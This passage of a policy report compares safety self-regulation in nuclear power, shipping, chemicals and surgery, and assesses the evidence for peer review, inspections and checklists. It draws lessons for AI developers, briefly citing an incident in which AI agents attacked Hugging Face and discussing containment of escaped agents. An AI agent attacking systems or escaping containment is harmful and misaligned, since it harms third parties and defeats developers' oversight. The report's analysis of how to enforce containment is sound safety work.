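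American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later that year. INPO describes its work in the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published in May 2026. Every company licensed to run or build a commercial nuclear plant in the United States belongs to INPO, which now has 22 members. INPO sets standards that go beyond the legal requirements the NRC enforces.

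The second layer followed the Chernobyl accident of 1986, which spread radioactive material across Europe. Operators founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in Moscow in 1989 because they believed they shared a "collective responsibility" to prevent another accident, according to Nuclear Engineering International. WANO is not a regulator. Its members include every organisation in the world that runs a nuclear power plant, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Operators* page.

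Governments adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety in 1994. Each member state reports on how it meets the treaty's articles, and the other members review the report and question the state about it at meetings held about every three years. The treaty sets no penalty for a state that ignores their advice.

### What happens in a peer review

A WANO review usually brings 18 to 25 experts to a plant, including staff from other operators. They watch a control-room crew handle a simulated emergency, observe work around the plant and examine how managers respond to problems. They also use performance data. The American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026) explains that operators can compare their plants with the rest of the industry, and that INPO issues a formal finding when it sees a large enough gap.

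The team presents its results to the utility's chief executive. In the United States, INPO also scores the plant from 1 to 5 and later checks that managers have fixed the problems. A smaller INPO team visits about two years after each WANO review. Weak plants get more visits and a recovery plan. If a company does not cooperate, INPO's chief executive can approach the company's chief executive and then its board, and INPO can suspend the company's membership.

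The public does not see the scores that plants receive. INPO argues that staff speak frankly only if their answers stay private, and WANO's ratings are also confidential, according to Nuclear Plant Journal (2018). The argument is reasonable, but confidentiality prevents people who live near a plant from seeing how its peers rate it, and prevents researchers from testing whether plants with low scores go on to have more accidents.

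### Why competitors police one another

The political scientist Joseph Rees explains the operators' motive in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). An accident at one plant can turn the public and regulators against all of them, so every operator depends on the worst one. Rees conducted more than 100 interviews and credits INPO with much of the improvement after Three Mile Island. He describes closed meetings where chief executives saw each other's results, so a poor score embarrassed the executive responsible in front of the whole industry.

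Embarrassment was not always enough to make a plant improve. Rees recounts that INPO had privately criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, with little effect. In March 1987, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that control-room staff had been sleeping on duty. INPO then criticised the company's management to its board, and senior executives left. INPO evidently had more influence over the company once the regulator had shut the plant down.

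The NRC still provides this backing. It keeps at least two inspectors at each operating site and can order a shutdown. If INPO discovers that a company has broken federal rules and not reported it, INPO must make sure the NRC finds out.

Insurance gives operators a financial reason to care about safety at each other's plants. The industry's mutual insurer receives the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)'s evaluations, which affect what INPO's members pay for insurance. If an accident causes more than $500 million in liability claims, operators contribute up to about $166 million for each large American reactor they run. A company with ten of these reactors could therefore owe about $1.7 billion for a competitor's accident.

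Fear of public hostility and tougher regulation is a better explanation for INPO's founding than this shared liability, which Devanney, a blogger, argues drove the industry to create it. In 1979, payments were limited to only $5 million per reactor, and claims from Three Mile Island, at about $71 million including legal costs, were too small to trigger any. Insurance may, however, help keep the system going today.

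### Fewer shutdowns

The average American reactor shut down unexpectedly several times a year in the early 1980s and now does so less than once a year. INPO reports two consecutive years of record-low rates, followed by a rise in late 2023 and early 2024. In July 2025, the NRC placed 92 of the 94 reactors it assessed in its best performance category.

INPO's contribution to this improvement is hard to measure because every American operator joined, leaving no comparison group. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), from the industry's trade association, NEI, also credits the utilities' own safety culture, a strong regulator and rules that focus on the largest risks. Profit is another explanation. In a 2012 study, the economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found that deregulation and consolidation raised reactors' operating performance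 by about 10%, mainly through fewer and shorter outages.

A plant can also run reliably while a serious danger develops. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a lining about a centimetre thick to hold back the pressure. The damage had not shown up in the plant's published safety indicators. INPO began special reviews for such leaks in 2003.

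### Accidents before and after Chernobyl

A direct count of accidents avoids some of these problems. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) lists 174 accidents from 1946 to 2014 and estimates the cost of each in 2013 dollars. The costs include property damage, clean-up, evacuation, lost output, fines and $6 million for each death. To calculate accident rates, the paper counts only accidents costing at least $20 million and divides by the number of reactors in operation.

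The accident rate fell from the 1970s and dropped significantly after Chernobyl. It then levelled off, and Wheatley and colleagues estimate the current rate at 0.002 to 0.003 per reactor per year, or about one accident a year worldwide. WANO may have helped, but better equipment and national regulation could also explain this timing.

The cost of accidents changed earlier, soon after Three Mile Island. Among accidents costing more than $20 million, the median cost fell from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards, but very expensive accidents became a larger share of the total. Under the distribution the researchers fitted to the later accidents, an accident that costs ten times as much is only about 3.5 times as rare. Fukushima alone accounts for nearly 60% of the cost of all 174 accidents. Accidents became less frequent after Chernobyl, but the researchers found no further change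 in the distribution of their costs.

One possible explanation is that better safety measures prevent moderate accidents but do less against extreme ones. Wheatley and colleagues also suggest that operators may have begun to report more small accidents, which would lower the median even if no plant had become safer.

The accident list has other weaknesses. The researchers searched English-language sources, so they probably missed accidents elsewhere. They also counted accidents at mines, at fuel factories and during transport, even though they divided by the number of reactors. Measuring severity in money also makes an accident look worse if a government orders a large evacuation or a plant stays closed for a long time.

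Wheatley and colleagues' forecasts are even less certain. They estimate a 50% chance of an accident at least as costly as Fukushima within 50 years, using the higher accident rate and a special adjustment for the largest accidents. With the lower rate and no adjustment, the period for the same chance is nearly 130 years. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) supports treating the largest accidents as a separate class, but it relies on the same list and acknowledges that its tests are weak for part of the data. Wheatley and colleagues warn of "tremendous estimation uncertainty".

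### What three severe accidents can reveal

Three accidents have severely damaged the cores of large power reactors: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, where three reactors melted down. The world's reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year). That is about one accident per 6,700 reactor-years.

If accidents happen independently and at a constant rate, a count of three is compatible with an expected number anywhere from 0.62 to 8.77, at 95% confidence:

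0.62 ÷ 20,000 ≈ 1 in 32,000 reactor-years

8.77 ÷ 20,000 ≈ 1 in 2,300 reactor-years

With 400 reactors running, the lower rate means one severe accident about every 80 years and the higher rate means one about every six.

Three accidents are also too few to show whether the risk fell after Chernobyl. Two happened in the first 4,000 or so reactor-years and one in the next 16,000, an eightfold drop in the observed rate. But if the risk had never changed, at least two of the three would still fall in the first fifth of the reactor-years about 10% of the time. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one severe accident per 10,000 reactor-years would take about 30,000 reactor-years without one, or 75 years with 400 reactors.

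### Counting precursors instead

Nuclear regulators study precursors, which are near misses that could have led to core damage. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission started its precursor programme after Three Mile Island and an earlier study of reactor risk. Its analysts take an event, such as the failure of a backup generator, and calculate how likely core damage was, given what had gone wrong. An event counts as a precursor if that probability was at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it was at least one in a thousand.

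The NRC found 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, its lowest total for any ten-year period. Even that total gives researchers much more data than three accidents in half a century. Precursors can also reveal a problem early. Sixteen precursors in the past three years involved emergency diesel generators, matching the record for a three-year period.

Using precursors to estimate risk assumes that operators report them and that the analysts' model includes the ways an accident could happen. Suppose a plant loses outside power and has two backup generators, each with a 1% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing both is one in 10,000. But if both generators are in a basement that can flood, one wave can disable them together, and the true chance is much higher.

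### Fukushima tested every layer

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and a tsunami about 14 metres high then flooded the plant's backup generators and electrical equipment. Japan was a party to the Convention on Nuclear Safety at the time, and the plant's owner, TEPCO, belonged to the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO).

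In 2007, IAEA experts reviewed Japan's nuclear regulator, which was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power, although the convention requires an effective separation between regulation and promotion. The reviewers judged the regulator independent in practice, but suggested that the law make this clearer. They also recommended clarifying how the regulator and a second safety body divided their work. Japan had not hosted the usual follow-up visit before the accident.

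The regulator and TEPCO had more specific warnings too. In 2008, TEPCO's own calculations suggested that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres, but the plant was prepared for only 5.7. The company asked for more research instead of building new defences, and gave the regulator the figure only four days before the disaster. The American NRC had also told Japan's regulator about measures for cooling a reactor after a major loss of equipment, but the regulator did not pass them on to operators. In 2012, a commission appointed by Japan's parliament called the accident man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulator and TEPCO.

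The international reviews were too mild and could not force anyone to act. WANO's reviews concentrated on how staff ran a plant rather than on whether its sea defences were high enough.

Japan replaced its regulator in 2012 with one outside the ministry that promotes nuclear power. In 2024, the new regulator refused to let a reactor at Tsuruga restart because an active fault might lie beneath it. WANO widened its reviews to cover emergency preparation and plant design, and now also requires reviews of operators' head offices. The NRC ordered American plants to prepare for natural disasters beyond those they were designed to withstand.

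Switzerland proposed amending the Convention on Nuclear Safety to apply stronger safety goals to existing plants, but the members could not agree on the amendment. In 2015 they instead adopted a declaration that repeats the convention's principles and creates no new requirements.

### Would AI developers police one another?

Nuclear operators have good reason to fear each other's accidents. Within months of the Fukushima accident, Germany permanently closed eight of its reactors, although no German company had caused it.

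AI developers share a reputation to some extent. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the scientists asked in their letter for containment rules for every developer, not just OpenAI. But a developer can gain from a competitor's accident, because a customer who loses confidence in one model can switch to another within hours. In 1979, by contrast, most American households had to buy electricity from their local utility, so utilities rarely competed for customers. Some utilities now compete and still share safety information, which suggests that competition makes cooperation harder but not impossible.

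After the Deepwater Horizon spill of 2010, a US presidential commission considered recommending an organisation modelled on INPO for the oil industry. Its co-chairman said this would be in addition to strong federal regulation, according to Claims Journal (2010). An AI version would also need the backing of a regulator that can halt a developer's work. Otherwise, a developer could leave the organisation when a review threatened a valuable release.

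Peer review would also be awkward for AI companies because the visitors, unlike embedded evaluators, would take any trade secrets they saw back to a competitor. As with aviation's methods, containment is probably the easiest place to start, since engineers can inspect a test environment without learning how the model inside it works. AI companies could also copy the nuclear industry's shared insurance. If each company had to help pay for damage caused by another's escaped agents, it would have a financial reason to ask how well the others contained theirs.

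## Evidence from shipping, chemicals and surgery

Every American nuclear operator belongs to INPO and almost every country belongs to ICAO, so researchers have few non-members to compare with members. Shipping, chemicals and surgery offer better comparisons, because some countries, companies and hospitals adopted a protocol later than others or not at all.

### The safety convention and the management code

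Governments adopted the first International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) after the Titanic sank in 1912. The current version, from 1974, sets minimum standards for how ships are built, equipped and operated. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopts these conventions but has no power to enforce them.

For decades the shipping rules dealt mainly with hardware, such as hulls, pumps and lifeboats. In 1987, the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise left a Belgian port with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The official inquiry blamed the company's managers as well as the crew. The IMO responded in 1993 with the International Safety Management (ISM) Code, which covers how a company runs its ships. A company must write down its safety procedures, report and analyse accidents and hazardous situations, audit itself,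 and name someone on shore who can take safety problems straight to top management. The code is the closest of the shipping rules to an AI developer's safety framework. It became compulsory for passenger ships, tankers and bulk carriers in July 1998 and for most other cargo ships in July 2002.

### How the choice of flag weakens the rules

A ship comes mainly under the law of its flag state, the country where the owner registers it. Owners can register in almost any country, wherever they live, and many choose Liberia, Panama or the Marshall Islands. Registries earn fees from each ship, so one that enforces SOLAS strictly may lose business to one that doesn't. Many registries also leave surveys to classification societies, private bodies that the owner chooses and pays, much as polluting plants in Gujarat chose their auditors. A country can therefore ratify every convention and still have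 unsafe ships at sea.

Under port-state control, the countries a ship visits can inspect it too. European maritime authorities began coordinating their inspections in 1982, four years after the tanker Amoco Cadiz spilled 223,000 tons of oil off France. Authorities in Latin America, Asia and other regions later formed groups to do the same.

An inspector boards the ship, checks its certificates and looks around. If something seems wrong, the inspector looks more closely, perhaps by testing the fire pumps or asking the crew to run a lifeboat drill. The owner gets a deadline for repairing minor defects. If the defects are serious, the port can detain the ship until the owner repairs them, and the owner loses income every day the ship is held.

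Ports apply the main conventions even to ships whose flag states have not ratified them, so an owner gains little by registering in a country that stays out, though a lenient flag may still be cheaper. The European group also grades flag states by how often ports detain their ships. Ships under poorly graded flags are inspected more often, and repeated detentions can lead to a ban from the region's ports.

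### Accidents after 45 changes in the rules

Knapp and Franses (2009), in *Does ratification matter and do major conventions improve safety and decrease pollution*, tested whether the conventions had worked. They collected data on 50,367 ship accidents from 1977 to 2007 and identified 45 milestones, such as a convention coming into force or a region starting inspections. For each month, their 29 statistical models related accidents or pollution to the rules in force and the number of countries that had ratified them. The models accounted for the ships' age and size, the season, shipping companies' earnings and inspections.

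The table counts the results that were statistically significant at the 10% level or better.

| Change studied | Estimates | Significant | Fewer accidents or less pollution | More accidents or pollution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More countries had ratified a convention | 65 | 21 | 16 | 5 |
| A rule had come into force | 260 | 87 | 45 | 42 |

If the conventions had no effect, about one estimate in ten would still pass this test by chance. That would be six or seven of the 65 estimates for ratification, each about equally likely to point to more harm or less. In fact, 16 point to less harm and five to more, which suggests that wider ratification went with fewer accidents. The results for rules coming into force are much less encouraging, with almost as many estimates pointing to more harm as to less. Knapp and Franses suggest that governments usually legislate after a disaster, so accidents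 may still be frequent when the new rule takes effect.

The ISM Code did better than most rules. Accidents of all three grades of severity became less frequent after it came into force. When Knapp and Franses looked at ship types separately, they found significant declines for dry bulk carriers and general cargo ships, though only at the 10% level, and none for tankers, container ships or passenger ships. New rules on life-saving equipment and fire tests took effect on the same day as the code's first stage, so their effects are hard to separate from the code's.

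The IMO publishes a "White List" of countries that have given full effect to its convention on training seafarers, and listed countries can refuse certificates from unlisted ones. Very serious accidents fell after the list appeared. Knapp and Franses recommend similar lists for other conventions, because the number of ratifications doesn't show which countries enforce a convention.

These models are a limited test, despite the number of accidents they cover. They use worldwide monthly totals, so they cannot compare a ship whose flag state had ratified a convention with a similar ship whose flag state had not. The number of ratifying countries and the quality of navigation equipment also both tend to rise over time, and the models do not measure technology separately. Ratification of SOLAS itself mostly had no significant effect, perhaps because so many countries had already ratified it. *Promoting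 Maritime Treaty Ratification* (2025), by the shipowners' association ICS, also describes ratification of the core conventions as very high, so few countries that have not ratified them remain for comparison.

### Inspections and later accidents

Port inspections vary from ship to ship, which should make them easier to study. *Analysis of the Maritime Inspection Regimes* (Knapp and Franses, 2006) found that frequent inspections of some ships did not necessarily make an accident less likely, and could even be associated with a higher risk.

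Inspectors choose ships they suspect, so this finding doesn't mean inspections cause accidents. Suppose suspect ships have a 4% chance of an accident each year, inspections reduce it to 3%, and uninspected ships have a 1% chance. Inspections would then prevent a quarter of the accidents on suspect ships, yet inspected ships would still have three times the accident rate of the others.

Inspections appear to get defects repaired. In a 2008 study of Swedish records, Pierre Cariou and colleagues found that inspectors recorded about 63% fewer deficiencies at a ship's next inspection. Some of that fall would probably have happened without the first inspection, because a ship in unusually bad condition on one visit is likely to be nearer its normal condition on the next.

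Heij, Bijwaard and Knapp (2011), in *Ship inspection strategies*, linked more than 400,000 ship arrivals from 2002 to 2007 with records of inspections and casualties. They concluded that ports could make ships considerably safer by giving more weight to the risk of a casualty when choosing which ships to inspect. In a later paper, Heij and Knapp explain that ports choose ships on the assumption that those likely to be detained are also likely to have an accident. The two risks can differ, since a ship with perfect papers may have an exhausted crew.

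This research supports better-targeted inspections, but it estimates a potential gain, not how many accidents port-state control has already prevented. Ship-level data can also reverse a conclusion drawn from totals. In the monthly models of the conventions, higher industry earnings usually went with more accidents. *Analysis of ship life cycles* (Bijwaard and Knapp, 2009) followed individual ships and found that for most ship types higher earnings went with fewer accidents. This may be because ships sail more in a boom, which raises the monthly total even if each owner spends more on maintenance. The paper also calls for more follow-up of the defects that inspectors find and for better implementation of the ISM Code, which had already been compulsory for years.

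### How Responsible Care works

In December 1984, gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The next year, the trade association of Canada's chemical producers made membership conditional on following Responsible Care, a set of safety and environmental principles. The American industry's association followed a few years later, and the programme spread to about 60 countries.

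Chemical companies share a reputation, as nuclear operators do. Members of the American trade association had to follow codes for preventing pollution, running chemical processes safely and preparing for emergencies, among other things. Each year, every member company assessed its own progress, and its chief executive signed the assessment and sent it to the association. At quarterly meetings, chief executives of leading companies could press the others to do better.

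Until 2002, members did not need outside certification that they followed the codes, and they faced no penalty for not following them. Many chemical companies never joined, so researchers could compare plants inside and outside the programme under the same national laws.

### Members' pollution

The best-known early study is King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) quotes Lenox as saying they sampled 1,500 chemical companies and allowed for differences in plant size and products. Members had reduced their pollution, but significantly more slowly than the rest of the industry.

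A company's reasons for joining could explain this. If companies with old, dirty plants joined to improve their image, members would look bad even if the programme helped them. King and Lenox also compared each plant with itself over time, which controls for permanent differences between plants, and found no significant effect in either direction.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, point out two weaknesses in this second comparison. The estimate was imprecise because few plants changed status, and the data on changes in output were poor. A plant whose output fell by 20% might report the change as 0.8, 8 or 80.

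The same researchers, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, studied 3,278 American plants from 1988 to 2001 in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013). A company's reasons for joining Responsible Care could also affect its pollution, so they looked for influences on the decision to join that should not affect pollution at the plant being studied. For example, political pressure over a New Jersey plant might persuade a company to join, which would bring its Louisiana plant into the programme too. The pressure in New Jersey gives the Louisiana plant no direct reason to pollute less, so any change there is more likely to come from the programme. Economists call such an influence an instrumental variable.

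Gamper-Rabindran and Finger estimated that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with equivalent plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase would cancel roughly three and a half years of progress. Members may have gained a good reputation without having to earn it, which weakened outside pressure to clean up.

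The finding that membership did not reduce pollution is more secure than the 15.9% figure. The researchers' earlier working paper, which used fewer plants, found no average effect on pollution per employee, and found increases of 7–9% in only some versions of the analysis. It also reported that members' toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee had been falling by 11.8% a year, compared with 2.6% for non-members, so without the statistical adjustment members would have looked much better than other companies.

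### Members' accidents

The same two researchers, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, found a very different result for safety in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* They counted 304 accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital, across 2,963 plants over the same years.

| Accidents per 100 plants per year | Rate |
|---|---|
| Non-members' plants, as recorded | 1.12 |
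| Members' plants, as recorded | 1.59 |
| Members' plants, as the model predicts with Responsible Care | 1.32 |
| Members' plants, as the model predicts without it | 4.31 |

Members had more accidents than non-members. According to the model, however, they would have had far more without the programme, so membership reduced their accidents by 69%:

(4.31 − 1.32) ÷ 4.31 ≈ 69%

There are good reasons to doubt the size of this effect. It is statistically significant only at the 10% level, and the reduction in fatal accidents is not significant. The calculation also implies that, without membership, members' plants would have been almost four times as accident-prone as non-members' plants actually were.

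The researchers repeated the analysis for the 212 accidents most closely related to the programme's safety codes, and the results are even odder. Without Responsible Care, the model predicts 6.70 of these accidents per 100 member plants a year, more than the 4.31 it predicts for accidents of every kind. The total should include these accidents, so at least one of the estimates must be well off.

The study also relies on a debatable instrumental variable, the share of a company's toxic releases that consisted of air pollutants it legally had to cut anyway. A company with a high share could promise to pollute less at little extra cost and gain good publicity. The researchers argue that this share has no direct effect on accidents, because equipment for cleaning exhaust gas differs from equipment for preventing explosions. But a company that has to refit a plant might replace dangerous old machinery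 at the same time.

### Why safety and pollution could differ

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran attribute the difference to the costs and benefits of each improvement for the company. An explosion can injure staff, destroy equipment and lead to lawsuits and higher insurance premiums. Managers can prevent some accidents by paying more attention to safety and correcting errors, and workers have an obvious interest in helping. Reducing pollution often requires expensive new equipment and mainly benefits people outside the company. Several of the pollutants were also unregulated, so releasing them cost the company little.

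This explanation is plausible even if the 69% figure is too high. The researchers conclude that self-regulation works best as a complement to government regulation. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) cite other studies of voluntary environmental programmes, some of which found them quite effective and others useless or counterproductive.

An AI developer similarly has its own reasons to stop a model from deleting the company's files or revealing customers' data, and a voluntary programme could help it do so. It has less reason to pay for safeguards against a biological attack whose victims would mostly be strangers.

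### What outside certification changed

From 2005, the American programme required every member to obtain certification from an independent third party rather than rely on its own assessment. But certification mainly covers a company's management system, meaning its procedures, training and records, and a company can have all of these and still release a lot of pollution.

*Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* tests the effect of the new requirement by comparing how accidents changed after 2005 at members' facilities and at similar facilities outside the programme. It covers 1,460 facilities from 1995 to 2010. Comparing changes is a better design than simply comparing members with non-members, but accidents are rare. If about 1.2% of facilities had an accident each year, as in the earlier years, only about 260 of the 21,741 yearly observations would include one. That is enough to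 detect a very large effect of certification but not a modest one.

The warning Gamper-Rabindran and Finger draw from their pollution study therefore covers only programmes without independent certification. Their data end in 2001, so they cannot show whether certification solved the problem.

### The surgical checklist

The World Health Organization published its surgical safety checklist in 2008. It has 19 items and takes a few minutes. Before the anaesthetic, staff confirm the patient's identity, the operation and any allergies. Before the first cut, everyone stops, team members introduce themselves by name and role, and they check whether the patient has received antibiotics and discuss what could go wrong. Before the patient leaves, a nurse confirms the count of instruments and sponges, and the team discusses what the patient needs for recovery.

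The checklist could work by catching a forgotten step, such as giving the antibiotic. It could also make it easier for a junior nurse to speak up later in the operation. Both effects depend on the team stopping and listening.

Alex Haynes, Atul Gawande and colleagues tested the checklist in eight hospitals, including ones in Seattle, London, Manila and Ifakara, Tanzania, and reported the results in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2009. They compared 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced it with 3,955 afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

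A reduction of nearly half in deaths is very large for a one-page checklist, and the study's design leaves room for other explanations. It had no comparison group of hospitals working without the checklist over the same period. Staff knew that researchers were watching, and the hospitals had agreed to take part. The number of deaths was also small, falling from about 56 to about 32. There is some evidence that the checklist worked by getting staff to follow safety steps, because the share of patients who received all six of the steps that researchers tracked rose from 34% to 57%.

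### Ontario's mandate

From July 2010, the Canadian province of Ontario required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. In a 2014 paper in the same journal, David Urbach and colleagues compared about 109,000 operations at 101 Ontario hospitals in the three months before each hospital introduced its checklist with about 106,000 in the three months after.

| | Before | After | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
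|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 0.71% | 0.65% | 0.91 (0.80 to 1.03) |
| Complications | 3.86% | 3.82% | 0.97 (0.90 to 1.03) |

An odds ratio below 1 means the outcome became less common. Neither change was statistically significant, although hospitals reported using the checklist in nearly all operations.

### A randomised trial in Norway

Arvid Steinar Haugen and colleagues ran a trial of the checklist in two Norwegian hospitals and published it in *Annals of Surgery* in 2015. Five surgical specialties began without the checklist and started using it one after another, in random order. During the rollout, some specialties used it while others did not, so a general improvement in care would have affected both groups.

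Complications occurred in 19.9% of 2,212 operations without the checklist and 11.5% of 2,263 with it. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, but this difference was not statistically significant. The trial is stronger evidence than either before-and-after study that the checklist can reduce complications, but it covered only two hospitals, and staff knew whether they were using the checklist.

### Why the results disagree

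Ontario's result does not rule out a useful effect, because its confidence interval includes a fall of about 20% in deaths, which would have saved roughly 150 patients in three months. Even the observed fall, from 0.71% to 0.65%, would mean about 60 fewer deaths if it was not due to chance. The study would have needed nearly 300,000 operations in each period, almost three times as many as it had, to have a good chance of detecting such a small change.

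But the interval does exclude a fall of nearly half, like the one in the eight hospitals, so a lack of data cannot explain the whole disagreement. Ontario's patients were at lower risk, and many had day surgery, so there were fewer deaths for a checklist to prevent. The eight-hospital study probably also overstated the checklist's effect, because it could not separate that effect from the effect of the attention that came with it.

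The third explanation is that hospitals did not really use the checklist. Lucian Leape, a leading researcher on patient safety, argued in an editorial published with the Ontario study that this was probably the case. The province required hospitals to report that they used the checklist, but not to give teams the training they needed to use it well.

Direct observation shows how far records can differ from practice. Shauna Levy and colleagues (2012) watched 142 operations at a children's hospital in Texas. Teams carried out an average of four of the 13 checklist items due before the first cut, and no team carried out all of them. But the hospital's records showed that staff had completed this part of the checklist every time.

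The effect of weak use on the average is simple to estimate. If proper use cut deaths by 47%, as in the eight hospitals, and careless use did nothing, Ontario's observed 9% fall in the odds of death would mean that teams used the checklist properly in about one operation in five:

0.09 ÷ 0.47 ≈ 19%

The upper limit of 20% would mean proper use in about 43% of operations. Both figures are estimates that rely on the 47%, which is probably too high, but they show how an effective protocol could look almost useless after a mandate.

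A Dutch study by Wilton van Klei and colleagues (2012) fits this explanation. At one university hospital, the odds of death were 56% lower when staff completed the whole checklist than before the hospital introduced it. The odds were no lower when staff completed only part of it. Part of this difference may reflect the patients' condition, because a team rushing to save someone who is bleeding heavily has less time to fill in a checklist.

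In South Carolina, 14 hospitals completed a voluntary programme that helped surgical teams adopt the checklist. Haynes and colleagues reported in 2017 that the death rate within 30 days of surgery fell from 3.38% to 2.84% at these hospitals between 2010 and 2013, while it rose from 3.50% to 3.71% at the state's other hospitals. The two groups had followed similar trends before the programme. However, the hospitals that completed it may have been more committed to safety in other ways, so the checklist may not account for the whole difference.

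The three explanations are compatible. The most reasonable reading is that the checklist prevents some complications when teams use it properly, that its effect on deaths is smaller than the first study suggested, and that Ontario's mandate increased paperwork more than it changed what surgical teams did.

### Formal adoption and actual use

In each field, an organisation can adopt a protocol formally without changing what people do.

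| Field | Formal adoption | Actual use |
|---|---|---|
| Shipping | The flag state ratifies SOLAS, and the company holds an ISM certificate | The pumps work, and the crew can launch the lifeboats |
| Chemicals | The company joins Responsible Care, and its chief executive signs a self-assessment | Managers correct hazards, and the plant releases less pollution |
| Surgery | A nurse ticks every box | The team stops, talks and acts on the answers |

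Studies that measure only adoption will tend to underestimate what a protocol can do and overestimate what a mandate will achieve. The Dutch and Texan studies are especially useful because they examined actual use, which researchers in shipping and chemicals mostly had to infer from accidents, pollution and official records.

Enforcement helps only if it applies to the behaviour that matters. Ontario enforced a duty to report compliance, and hospitals reported that theirs was nearly perfect. A port inspector who asks for a lifeboat drill sees whether the crew can do it, and can keep the ship in port if they can't. Port-state control therefore has the better design, although the accident data don't yet show how much it has achieved. None of these studies varied enforcement at random while keeping the protocol the same, so the evidence for penalties is less direct than the evidence for using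 protocols properly.

Punishment is not always necessary. The Norwegian surgical teams used the checklist even though they faced no fine for skipping it. The chemical industry's Responsible Care program, which also had no penalties, may have reduced accidents, though not pollution.

AI inspectors could run an equivalent of the lifeboat drill. Suppose a developer's rules require staff to stop a test run after a severe alert. Inspectors could trigger a false alert without warning, instead of reading the rule, and time how long the staff take to stop the run.
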